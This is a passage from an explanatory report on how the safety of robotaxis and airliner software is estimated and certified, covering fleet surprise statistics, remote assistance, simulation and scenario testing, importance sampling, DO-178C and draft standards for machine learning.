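One remedy is to train only on dangerous examples, but someone has to decide which examples count as dangerous. The network has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as from crashes. Feng, Liu and their colleagues used this approach in *dense reinforcement learning*, which concentrates training on the critical moments. They taught simulated cars to create danger for a car under test. This speeds up the search for failures but doesn't by itself teach the tested car to avoid them.

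Some later work tries to make up for the lack of experience with rare situations. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that crash prediction must learn from crashes that did not happen. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, to driving. Simulation can produce any number of dangerous situations, but training on them helps on the road only if they resemble real ones.

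Liu and Feng also suggest making dangerous situations less common, for instance with roadside sensors that detect what the car's own sensors cannot. A sensor beyond the bend could warn a car about the oncoming traffic at the roadworks. They caution that the extra information can slow the car's decisions or make them worse.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Developers can estimate how often they will meet a new kind of situation, even though they can't list the ones they have missed. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If a log of N surprises contains N₁ kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly N₁/N.

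N₁ of the N surprises in the log are the only ones of their kind. Each of these would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest of the log, so a surprise picked from the log at random has an N₁/N chance of being new in this sense.

Suppose a fleet logs 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, and 200 of them are one-offs. About one in five of its next surprises should then be new, or about one new kind every 5 million miles. In Koopman's world with 100 kinds of surprise, a log of 1,000 surprises would contain almost no one-offs. In the world with 100,000 kinds, it would contain about 990. The difference would already show after 100 million miles and about 100 surprises, when the developers would expect about 37 one-offs in the world with 100 kinds and nearly 100 in the other.

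This works only if the log records situations whether or not the car fails in them. If developers log only failures and fix each kind immediately, every kind will appear exactly once, and the formula will predict that every future failure will be new, even if they have already fixed everything.

The result also depends on how finely people sort the situations. If a worker with a stop sign at night counts as a different kind from the same worker by day, the log will contain more one-offs. Like the mileage calculations, the estimate applies only to driving that resembles the driving in the log, so a fleet that moves to a snowy city needs a new one. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful the unseen situations are. One new surprise in five may be tolerable if the car usually responds by stopping needlessly, but not if it usually drives into oncoming traffic.

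### When a whole fleet meets the same surprise

A single event can put hundreds of cars in an unexpected situation at once, although Koopman's example treats surprises as separate events. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point and that Waymo cars across the city froze mid-ride.

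Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it goes. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo directed the fleet to pull over and park, and later began updating the software in every car to provide more context about regional power cuts.

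Human drivers faced the same unlit traffic lights, but each could decide separately. Waymo's cars ran the same software, so they could hesitate for the same reason, and they relied on the same small group of people for help. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

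A flood could be more dangerous if the software mistook deep water for a wet road. Because the cars run identical software, one good correction can protect the whole fleet, but a first group of cars may drive into the water before that correction is made.

### Remote help as the fallback

The remote assistants who were overwhelmed in San Francisco are the industry's main fallback for corner cases. Koopman thinks robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without these assistants. He also thinks four conditions must hold for remote help to keep a car safe.

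The car's software has to detect when it needs help, and may fail to if it is overconfident. The remote assistant then has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call. A live picture of a person lying in the road may not show whether the car struck them or they tripped, and a "road closed" sign may be a quarter of a mile behind the car. The assistant also needs enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem. Finally, assistants must very rarely make dangerous mistakes, because the car often cannot catch them. For example, if the car requested help because it could not detect whether a light was red, it cannot check the assistant's answer.

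The companies describe a smaller role for remote assistants. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a reply to Senator Edward Markey, Interiano (2026) says that the trucking company Aurora designs its trucks to stay safe even if no assistant responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its assistants only give advice, that the car can reject it, and that a car may ask even when it could confidently proceed. Tesla allows its remote operators to do more, including drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

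On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin prompted an assistant in Michigan to say whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no. The car had the ability to reject bad advice, but it drove past the bus. This error shows that Waymo's cars can act on a wrong answer, though it doesn't show how often assistants are wrong.

Outsiders don't know how often the cars need help. Markey asked seven companies, and all refused to say. Waymo's staffing does give an upper limit on the time its assistants spend helping. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which provide over 400,000 rides a week. That is 11,760 hours of staffing a week, or less than two minutes per ride even if the assistants were never idle. They also do simple tasks such as checking whether a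 car is clean, so the time spent on difficult driving must be lower still, though a few seconds of help may decide whether a ride ends safely.

Such a staff can handle ordinary days and still fail in a blackout. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, 25 assistants would be busy, so 70 would be plenty. If a blackout made 1,000 of the cars ask for help every two minutes, those cars alone would need 250 assistants. These request rates are invented to illustrate a real staffing problem. Koopman urges companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one.

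California publishes how often test cars disengage. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, cites state figures showing that the developer Nuro fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, while Waymo and Zoox improved. These figures come from cars with a human driver aboard, so they are a poor guide to how often a driverless car requests help.

### Whether larger models will shorten the tail

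In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), Koopman predicts that companies will not eliminate the remote human role this decade, and probably not in the next. He argues that the world keeps changing and that there may be too many rare events to train on. He adds that retraining sometimes fails even for a known problem, and suspects that the cause is *end-to-end learning*, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving. With this approach, engineers may struggle to work out which new examples would correct a fault.

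Recent events are consistent with his view. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands to 15 American cities and beyond. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company recalled its cars in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic. But a growing fleet would meet more surprises even if each car were improving, so these reports can't show whether new kinds of surprises are becoming rarer per mile.

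Optimists hope that a large enough model will not need an example of every situation. Liu and Feng find this promising because people learn to drive in less than 100 hours, mostly by applying what they already know about the world. They point to the reasoning abilities of large language and vision models, but warn that these models also generate false information. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, calls the idea that reasoning will emerge from scale a "technically unfounded gamble" and wants systems that combine learning with explicit reasoning. His criticism is a good reason not to assume that large models will generalise to new situations, but it isn't evidence that they won't.

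The developers' best evidence is Waymo's record. The company told Markey that requests for help per mile had fallen materially, and that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over their first 127 million driverless miles. If that comparison is fair, a car can have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers before anyone has solved the problem of rare situations. But the cars achieved this with remote assistants available, and we can't tell from the record how much of the improvement came from larger models. Waymo also gave no figures for the fall in requests, and a car may request help less often because it has become more capable or because its software assigns higher confidence to its mistakes.

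Waymo says it tracks requests for help by city. If its software generalises well, cars entering a new city should need little more help per mile than in the old ones, without making more errors. If many rare situations are specific to one city, requests or errors should jump with each new city and then fall as the developers collect data there.

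## What simulation and scenario tests can show

Developers can stage rare dangers on a test track or, much more cheaply, in a computer simulation, rather than wait for a fleet to encounter them. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and testers can repeat the same few seconds after every software update.

### From a list of skills to a crash rate

A scenario is a short piece of traffic, such as another car cutting in. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, distinguish three levels of detail. At the roadworks, a *functional* scenario would describe the situation in words, such as "a worker with a stop sign controls the one open lane". A *logical* scenario turns the words into ranges, for example a car approaching at 15 to 35 miles per hour and a worker standing 10 to 100 metres beyond the bend. A *concrete* scenario fixes every value,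 say 25 miles per hour and 40 metres, so that a computer can run it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, set out a procedure for outside testers who cannot see into a car's software. In *Part II*, published in October 2026, they tried it in simulation on Autoware, an open-source driving system:

1. They took the operational design domain, in this case city streets in daylight and fair weather, and listed 14 skills that a car needs there.
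2. They chose the parameters that define each case. For a car cutting in, these are the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds.
3. They used records of human driving to find out how common each combination is. For cut-ins they had 11,701 recorded examples.
4. They picked the cases to run, skipping those that need no reaction and those in which no driver could avoid a crash. They tested most densely where the car would have to brake unusually hard.
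5. They ran each case three times, because the software may act differently each time. One collision failed the case, and one failed case failed the skill.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. It hit nobody in 150 runs with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but it collided in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues attach a 95% confidence level to a pass by assuming that a car that passes one case will also pass all sufficiently similar ones. That seems reasonable for a car that brakes a little later as the gap shrinks, but software can also fail abruptly in a case that falls between two it has passed.

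These results don't show how often the car would crash in service. To get a rate, testers multiply the chance of a crash in each scenario by how often the scenario occurs, and add up the products. Waymo leaves this step out of the tests that Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. Waymo instead requires its software to do about as well as a model of an attentive human driver, or better, in each group of scenarios. This avoids having to guess how often very rare events happen, but the tests can't produce an overall crash rate, and Kusano and colleagues don't claim that they do.

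### Testing danger more often than it occurs

With the right weights, testers can make dangerous situations far more common than they are on the road and still recover the real crash rate. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Let p(x) be the chance of situation x in a mile of real driving and q(x) its chance in a mile of testing. When the car crashes in situation x, the testers count p(x)/q(x) of a crash instead of a whole one. Over n test miles, the estimate is

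crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where c(xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashed on mile i and 0 if it didn't. If a situation is 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, each crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose a car can crash in only two situations. It crashes 10% of the time when another driver runs a red light in front of it, and 50% of the time at roadworks with a worker beyond the bend. Testers simulate 1,000 miles of driving and include each situation in 40% of those miles.

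| | Driver runs a red light | Worker with a stop sign beyond a bend |
|---|---|---|
| How often it happens on the road, p | once in 100,000 miles | once in 250,000 miles |
| Share of test miles, q | 40% | 40% |
| Crashes in 1,000 test miles | 40 | 200 |
| Weight of each crash, p/q | 0.000025 | 0.00001 |
| Weighted crashes | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The weighted crashes add up to 0.003 in 1,000 miles, or 3 per million miles, which is the car's true rate. Simulating ordinary traffic would take about 83 million miles to give an equally precise answer.

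Now suppose nobody thought of the worker. The testers put red-light runners into 80% of the miles and see 80 crashes, each with a weight of 0.0000125, which gives an estimate of 1 crash per million miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash about 3 times per million miles, according to the data that Liu and colleagues use, so a car that is no safer than people looks three times as safe. More testing will narrow the margin of error but won't correct the estimate.

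Including the worker very rarely is almost as bad. If the worker appears in one test mile in 10,000, about 95% of 1,000-mile tests will contain no crash at the roadworks and will again give an estimate of about 1 per million. In most of the others, a single heavily weighted crash will raise the estimate to about 41 per million. The average over many tests is correct, but a developer usually runs the test once and will probably get a reassuringly low estimate.

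### Training the traffic to be dangerous

Real traffic has far more than two possible situations because many vehicles can each brake, accelerate or change lanes at any moment, so testers can't write out q by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose q. The simulated cars around the tested car behave like recorded human drivers nearly all the time. The network determines when one of them should make a dangerous move, and with what probability.

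In one trial task, training only on critical moments meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps. Feng and colleagues rewarded the network for making the final estimate more precise, because a network that causes as many crashes as possible may neglect some kinds of crash. When the network learned from traffic it was controlling, crashes became more common during training, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They avoided this error by collecting the training data with a fixed rule for choosing dangerous moves.

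On a simulated two-lane highway, the method needed 91,000 short runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulated traffic. The next tests put a real Lincoln running Autoware on physical tracks, surrounded by virtual cars. The method needed 156 runs on the highway track, compared with 25 million, and 117 on the urban track, compared with 21 million. The claim that it speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 is based on these figures.

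Feng and colleagues call the method unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same result as their simulation of ordinary traffic. This does not show that the simulation matches real roads. The tests also varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, leaving out factors such as weather.

By 2026, Liu's group had extended the approach to complete laps of a simulated town with roundabouts, traffic lights and unprotected left turns. From about 3,500 laps, they estimated that Autoware would crash 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The continuous traffic also exposed faults that tests of separate scenarios would probably have missed. At one roundabout, Autoware got stuck only when another car edged in at a particular relative position, and such an abrupt failure can lie between two test cases that the system passes. The Autoware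 developers fixed the fault after the group reported it.

Autoware is a research system, and Liu and colleagues don't suggest that its crash rate applies to commercial robotaxis. To demonstrate the method, they also tested a Tesla on a track, with a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases. Even if they had chosen the cases at random, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

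### Searching for the likeliest failure

Importance sampling estimates how often failures happen. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way for a failure to happen, which may matter more to a developer who wants to prevent failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace the older TCAS.

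The search was for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulator used random numbers to vary the pilots' manoeuvres, and a learning program chose those numbers. The program earned a large reward for a near-collision and otherwise lost more points the farther apart the aircraft stayed. Its score also included, for each step, the logarithm of the probability of the pilots' manoeuvres. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the paths that ended in a near-collision, the most probable scored highest.

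The program found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. Random sampling on two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The 18% is the success rate of a search designed to make ACAS X fail, so it does not measure the risk of flying. In a separate set of almost 6 million simulated encounters, the chance of a near-collision was 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS.

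In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond. The instruction to climb was right when ACAS X issued it, but by the time the pilot obeyed, the aircraft was below the other one, so it climbed towards it. When three aircraft were involved, the system coordinated them in pairs, and each could receive contradictory messages from the other two. All three then held the same vertical speed and converged.

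Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X team, which used them to guide development and assess the remaining risk. The team already knew about the three-aircraft flaw and was working on it. Other failures may not be worth preventing. If a pilot suddenly climbs steeply into the path of an aircraft that is about to pass overhead, only an earlier alert could help, but alerting earlier would produce more needless alerts.

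The same search can compare two systems. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 10 that led to a near-collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS, and 22 that led to one under TCAS but not under ACAS X. A car developer could use this to look for situations that a software update handles worse than the previous version, which is more informative than restarting the mileage count and waiting.

In the simulation, though, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. When the search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the program had missed one. Ruling out failures requires a proof, which researchers have since attempted for a neural-network version of ACAS X.

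### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo has tested its software in simulations of real crashes. *Replaying real life* (2021) describes how the company used police files to reconstruct 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, leaving out crashes in conditions where its cars did not operate. It then put its software in the place of one of the drivers. This gave 91 simulations, because in many crashes the software could replace either the driver who caused the conflict or the one who had to respond.

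The software avoided all 52 crashes when it took the role of the driver who caused the conflict. This is less impressive than it sounds, because many of these drivers did things the software doesn't do, such as speeding through a red light. The result shows that the software would not repeat those drivers' mistakes in those places, but it can't show that the software makes no dangerous mistakes of its own. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that driverless cars may get into kinds of conflict that are missing from human crash records.

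The 39 simulations in the responding role are more informative. The software avoided 32 crashes and made 4 less severe. In the other 3, a car hit the software's vehicle from behind.

But many of the original drivers may have been drunk or distracted, so beating them is a low standard. Scanlon and colleagues therefore modeled a driver who is sober and always watching the danger, a standard no real person meets all the time. They compared this model with Waymo's software in the 16 cases that required sudden braking or steering. The software prevented 12 of the crashes and the model prevented 10. Each also made some crashes less severe, and in total the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%.

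Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues republished the comparison in April 2026 with the same figures. A difference of two crashes in 16 is too small to be strong evidence on its own. The injury results are more persuasive. In all six crashes the model failed to prevent, the risk of injury was lower with the software, mainly because it reacted earlier.

The comparison covers only the last moments before a crash. The model took over from Waymo's software at the speed and position the software had chosen, so it also benefited from the software's earlier caution. That caution alone had prevented 20 of the crashes. Scanlon and colleagues also used a single reconstruction of each crash, mostly without the surrounding traffic that a swerving car might have hit. They did not test what would happen if part of the system failed.

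### Whether the simulator is right

A precise estimate from a simulator can still be wrong if the simulator is inaccurate. The usual objection to simulation is therefore that developers must prove the simulator is accurate before they can use its results to show that the car is safe.

Sensors are one difficulty. In the lap tests, Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the exact position of every vehicle, so their figure measures how well Autoware makes decisions with perfect perception. A poor result is still worrying, but a good one would be weak evidence of how a car performs when it has to recognise a worker's sign in low sun. Kusano and colleagues prefer to build simulations from sensor data that Waymo has recorded on a test track, because real recordings include noise. Waymo also uses artificial sensor data, especially for scenes that are hard to stage, but developers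 often have the fewest real recordings of those scenes to check the artificial data against.

Other road users are harder to simulate. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains how Waymo checks whether a car would have crashed if its safety driver had not taken over. Waymo simulates what the software would have done from that moment and checks whether the simulated car overlaps with anything in the recording. But a recorded driver behind the car was responding to the safety driver's actions. If the software would have braked harder, the recorded driver's car may pass through the back of the simulated one. Waymo then has to simulate how that driver would have reacted, so the result depends on its model of human behavior.

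Simulated drivers who are too careful make the car being tested look safer than it is, and reckless ones can make it look less safe. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares computer-generated crashes with real ones. In real crashes, drivers brake harder as the collision approaches, but the vehicles in two earlier generators, LD-scene and Strive, mostly kept accelerating. A car might fail such a scenario even though a real driver would have left it room to escape. The paper's own generator, CrashSim, reproduces the braking much better.

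Liu and colleagues based their simulated drivers on human mistakes, such as overlooking a nearby vehicle, and adjusted how often each mistake occurred until the crashes matched real statistics. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan data. This match does less to confirm that the simulation is faithful than Liu and colleagues think, because they had already tuned the simulation to crash data. A better check would be to predict crashes in another city without further tuning and compare the predictions with that city's records.

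### Scenarios missing from the list

Even a perfect simulator runs only the scenarios someone gives it. Testers measure *coverage*, the share of some list or range that their tests have reached. The 14 skills in the Autoware test, for instance, correspond to crash types that make up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county. But a test of one left-turn crash doesn't cover all the ways a left turn can go wrong. Trying every combination of ten values for each of ten parameters would take 10 billion runs. And if a parameter is missing from the list, such as whether somebody is holding the pole of a stop sign, coverage can reach 100% without any test of it.

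Some researchers now use generative models to add to the list of test scenarios. In Hodge and colleagues' method, a language model generates difficult layouts of obstacles from an autonomous system's requirements and a description of its surroundings. A second model critiques each layout, and a simulator runs the improved version. Depending on the result, the first model generates either a similar layout or a new kind. Hodge and colleagues report that their method finds more hazards than baseline methods, and it runs on a laptop.

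A language model's training text describes far more situations than any test team has met, so the model may well suggest the worker with the sign. Testers can use a proposed scenario to find and fix faults, but they can't use it to calculate a crash rate until someone finds out how often it occurs, which is its p(x). Two models may also miss the same scenarios, much as separately written programs can fail on the same input.

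### Matching simulation to track and road

The best reply to these objections is that people can test simulators too. They can stage a scenario on a track, run the same scenario in simulation, and compare when the car brakes and how close it comes to a collision. Kusano and colleagues use track tests to check Waymo's simulated results this way. In aviation, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) lists checking the simulation tools among the purposes of test flights with scripted encounters. Before deployment, testers flew ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS directly, across the United States for nine months. A UN rule also addresses the credibility of tests for automated cars.

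Simon Burton, then a safety director at the supplier Bosch, argues in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet* (2020) that developers must make such checks before they use simulation to justify less real-world testing. He expects simulation to be most useful for rare cases that engineers already know about and for tests too dangerous to stage. He thinks some real-world driving will always be necessary because simulation is less effective against triggers that nobody has identified.

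When a track test matches a simulation, the match supports only the parts of the simulation that were real on the track. Liu and colleagues put an Autoware car on a track, and it crashed in ways consistent with their simulation. But the surrounding traffic was virtual and they again bypassed perception, so the runs mainly tested how the physical car moves. The Feng experiments also used virtual traffic, so they could not show whether real drivers behave differently from simulated ones.

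Road data can fill some of this gap. Hard braking and near misses happen often enough to measure, so a developer can predict their rates in simulation and then check the predictions against the fleet's later records. If the predictions are wrong, there is little reason to trust the simulator's estimates of deaths. Even if they are right, the developer still has to assume that the simulator remains accurate in rarer and more violent situations, where there is almost no road data to check it against. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejects relying on either simulation or real driving alone to decide that a car is ready.

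## Evidence from design and development: aviation standards and mathematical proof

Road tests and simulations show how a system behaves. Aviation regulators also judge software by how engineers developed it, because no practical test can show that it fails rarely enough. Butler and Finelli estimated that one copy of a flight-critical system would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing.

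### Where one in a billion comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the systems of large passenger aircraft under rule 14 CFR 25.1309, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended. Engineers list the ways failures could affect the aircraft, called *failure conditions*, and must make the most harmful ones the rarest. No single fault may cause a failure condition that would probably destroy the aircraft, and the average probability of such a condition must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

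An older piece of European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, explains the number. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and problems with the aircraft's systems accounted for about 10% of them. It seemed reasonable to demand that new aircraft do no worse, which allowed their systems one serious accident in 10 million hours. Nobody can check that total until they have analysed every system on the aircraft, so *AMJ 25.1309* "arbitrarily" assumed that about 100 failure conditions could stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. It gave each one a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion flight hours.

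The target combines an old accident rate with a round number, but it is still demanding. If all the aircraft of one type fly a total of 100 million hours, a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of occurring. A hundred such conditions would together still cause about ten serious accidents. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, although the assumption of 100 failure conditions was made for a typical large aircraft.

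The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) recommended formal analysis because aircraft had become too complex for engineers to judge some failures from tests and past experience alone. For hardware, engineers can often use this analysis to calculate a failure rate. If an accident requires two locks to fail, and each fails independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

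Engineers have no comparable figure for a programming error. They assign the software a level from A to E based on how much harm an error could do, then meet the objectives for that level in DO-178C, the industry's software standard. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* matches the five levels to five degrees of severity.

| Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
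|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | every condition inside every decision |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | every outcome of every decision |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | no set amount |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | 0 | nothing |

### One function from hazard to code

A thrust reverser redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If it opened in flight, the pilots could lose control. If the safety assessment classes this as catastrophic and the software alone decides when the reverser may open, the software is level A.

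The engineers begin with a high-level requirement, such as "the reverser opens only on the ground". A more detailed requirement specifies how the software should meet it: open the reverser if the pilot has pulled the lever, the left wheels are carrying weight and the right wheels are carrying weight. The programmer writes this as one "if" statement with three conditions.

*Traceability* means that each requirement can be traced to the code and tests for it, and each piece of code can be traced back to a requirement. Code without a requirement is suspect because nobody asked for it or considered what it might do. Reviewers compare the requirements with the hazard, and the code with the requirements. At level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require *independence*, which means that someone other than the author does the checking.

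Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise, which engineers call *structural coverage*. One test in which all three conditions are true runs the whole "if" statement, which would satisfy level C. Level B also requires a test in which the reverser stays shut, such as one where the pilot has not pulled the lever. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten to check the right wheels.

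At Level A, the testers must show that each condition can change the result on its own, so they run one test with every condition true and three more, each with a different condition false. The test with no weight on the right wheels exposes the mistake. This method needs four tests, while testing every combination would need eight. For a decision with ten conditions, the numbers would typically be 11 and 1,024.

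Neither development standards nor mathematical proof ensures that the requirements are correct. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind, and one main landing gear touched down about nine seconds before the other. The software kept the thrust reversers closed until there was weight on both, so they opened late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The rule was meant to prevent a different accident but contributed to this one, and comparing the code with its requirements would not have revealed the problem.

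### What a disciplined process shows

A team that has met every DO-178C objective has good evidence that it knew what the program should do, that the program does it in the tested cases, and that the code contains nothing unexplained. Meeting the objectives doesn't give the team a measured failure rate. DO-178C warns that a software level does not imply one, so engineers can't use "level A" in a calculation as a failure rate of one per billion hours.

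The argument for accepting the software anyway comes from experience. The FAA attributes aviation's safety record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and analysis, and managing risks in service. Engineers have built airliner software this way for decades, and accidents in which the code departed from its requirements have been very rare.

But the record supports a weaker claim than the target requires. By the 3/λ rule, 100 million flight hours without a software catastrophe show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3 per 100 million hours. This bound is 30 times the limit for a single failure condition. Combining several aircraft types gives more hours, but requires assuming that their software is about equally good.

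Aviation's safety record also depends on more than the software standard. Airliners have trained pilots, strict maintenance and investigators who study every serious accident, and their software changes slowly. No one has run a comparable fleet without DO-178C to show how much the standard contributes. A car maker that adopted the standard's objectives but updated its software every week could not fairly cite aviation's record as evidence of safety. That record also includes two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in which the software did what its requirements specified.

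### Where machine learning breaks the chain

Suppose the engineers replace the weight sensors with a camera and train a neural network to recognise when the aircraft is on the ground. The high-level requirement stays the same, but a reviewer now finds perhaps 100,000 labelled pictures and a million numerical weights below it, instead of three conditions.

The FAA describes this as a break in the links between requirements. A designer can normally explain why a detailed requirement follows from the one above it. With a learned system, the detailed requirements are in effect the trained network, and nobody can say which of its weights represent "the right wheels are down". Engineers also find it hard to list the ways such a component might go wrong, a standard step in safety analysis, because they may be unable to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance.

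Structural coverage also fails for neural networks. The code that runs a simple network consists mostly of loops that multiply numbers, add them up and replace negative results with zero, and processing a single picture can execute every line. A network with random weights would reach the same coverage as a trained one, because the code is identical. The weights determine how the network behaves, so testers could reach 100% coverage without learning anything about that behaviour.

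Engineers can write requirements for the data instead. They might require at least 5,000 pictures of night landings in rain, and a reviewer could count them. But the reviewer can't tell from the count how the network will respond to low sun on a snow-covered runway. EASA (2026) told aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific that it expects evidence of how developers selected and labelled their data, and whether the data represent the conditions of use. It also expects developers to show that the network copes with inputs outside its training set. This evidence is sensible to ask for, but the data can still omit conditions that nobody thought to include.

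### Standards still in draft

The main attempt to repair the chain is a standard called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for neural networks, describes the standard's development process as a W, or two Vs side by side. In the left V, engineers design and validate the learned model. In the right V, they implement the model on the aircraft's computer and verify that version, reusing much of DO-178C.

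The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only models that train on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. The reverser's camera would be excluded, because an error could be catastrophic. The committee also treats safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That makes a measured error rate part of the evidence, which aviation had not relied on for conventional software.

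The limit to level C makes this more reasonable. A major failure is allowed about once in 100,000 hours, and Ladkin and Littlewood found that testing could show whether a system meets that target. For level A, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure. If learned components perform only functions whose errors do limited harm, people can therefore test those functions.

The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. An analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, should follow in June 2027.

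EASA's proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, are also unfinished. EASA wrote them in response to the European Union's AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. The proposed rules cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A machine that works with little or no human intervention, such as a robotaxi, would belong to EASA's category of "advanced automation". EASA's 2023 roadmap included that category, but the technical guidance on it is still a draft concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June.

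In its roadmap, the FAA plans to move gradually. It expects its existing rules for aircraft systems to be adequate for AI that stops learning before it enters service, but considers the existing software guidance inadequate. For now, it settles the details project by project and wants companies to gain experience where failures do less harm. Each retrained version needs its own assurance, which limits how often a company can update its system. Systems that keep learning in flight remain a research topic. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify either kind with confidence.

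### Proving something about a neural network

Testing samples a network's behaviour, but a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Engineers call this *formal verification*. Take a toy network with one input, x, between 0 and 3, whose output is

2 × max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Suppose its output must never exceed 5. When x is at most 1, the second term is zero, so the output is 2x, which is at most 2. When x is above 1, the output is 2x − (x − 1), or x + 1, which is at most 4. These two calculations prove that the output never exceeds 5 for any x in the range.

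The best-known real example is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. An early design stored its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table using less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

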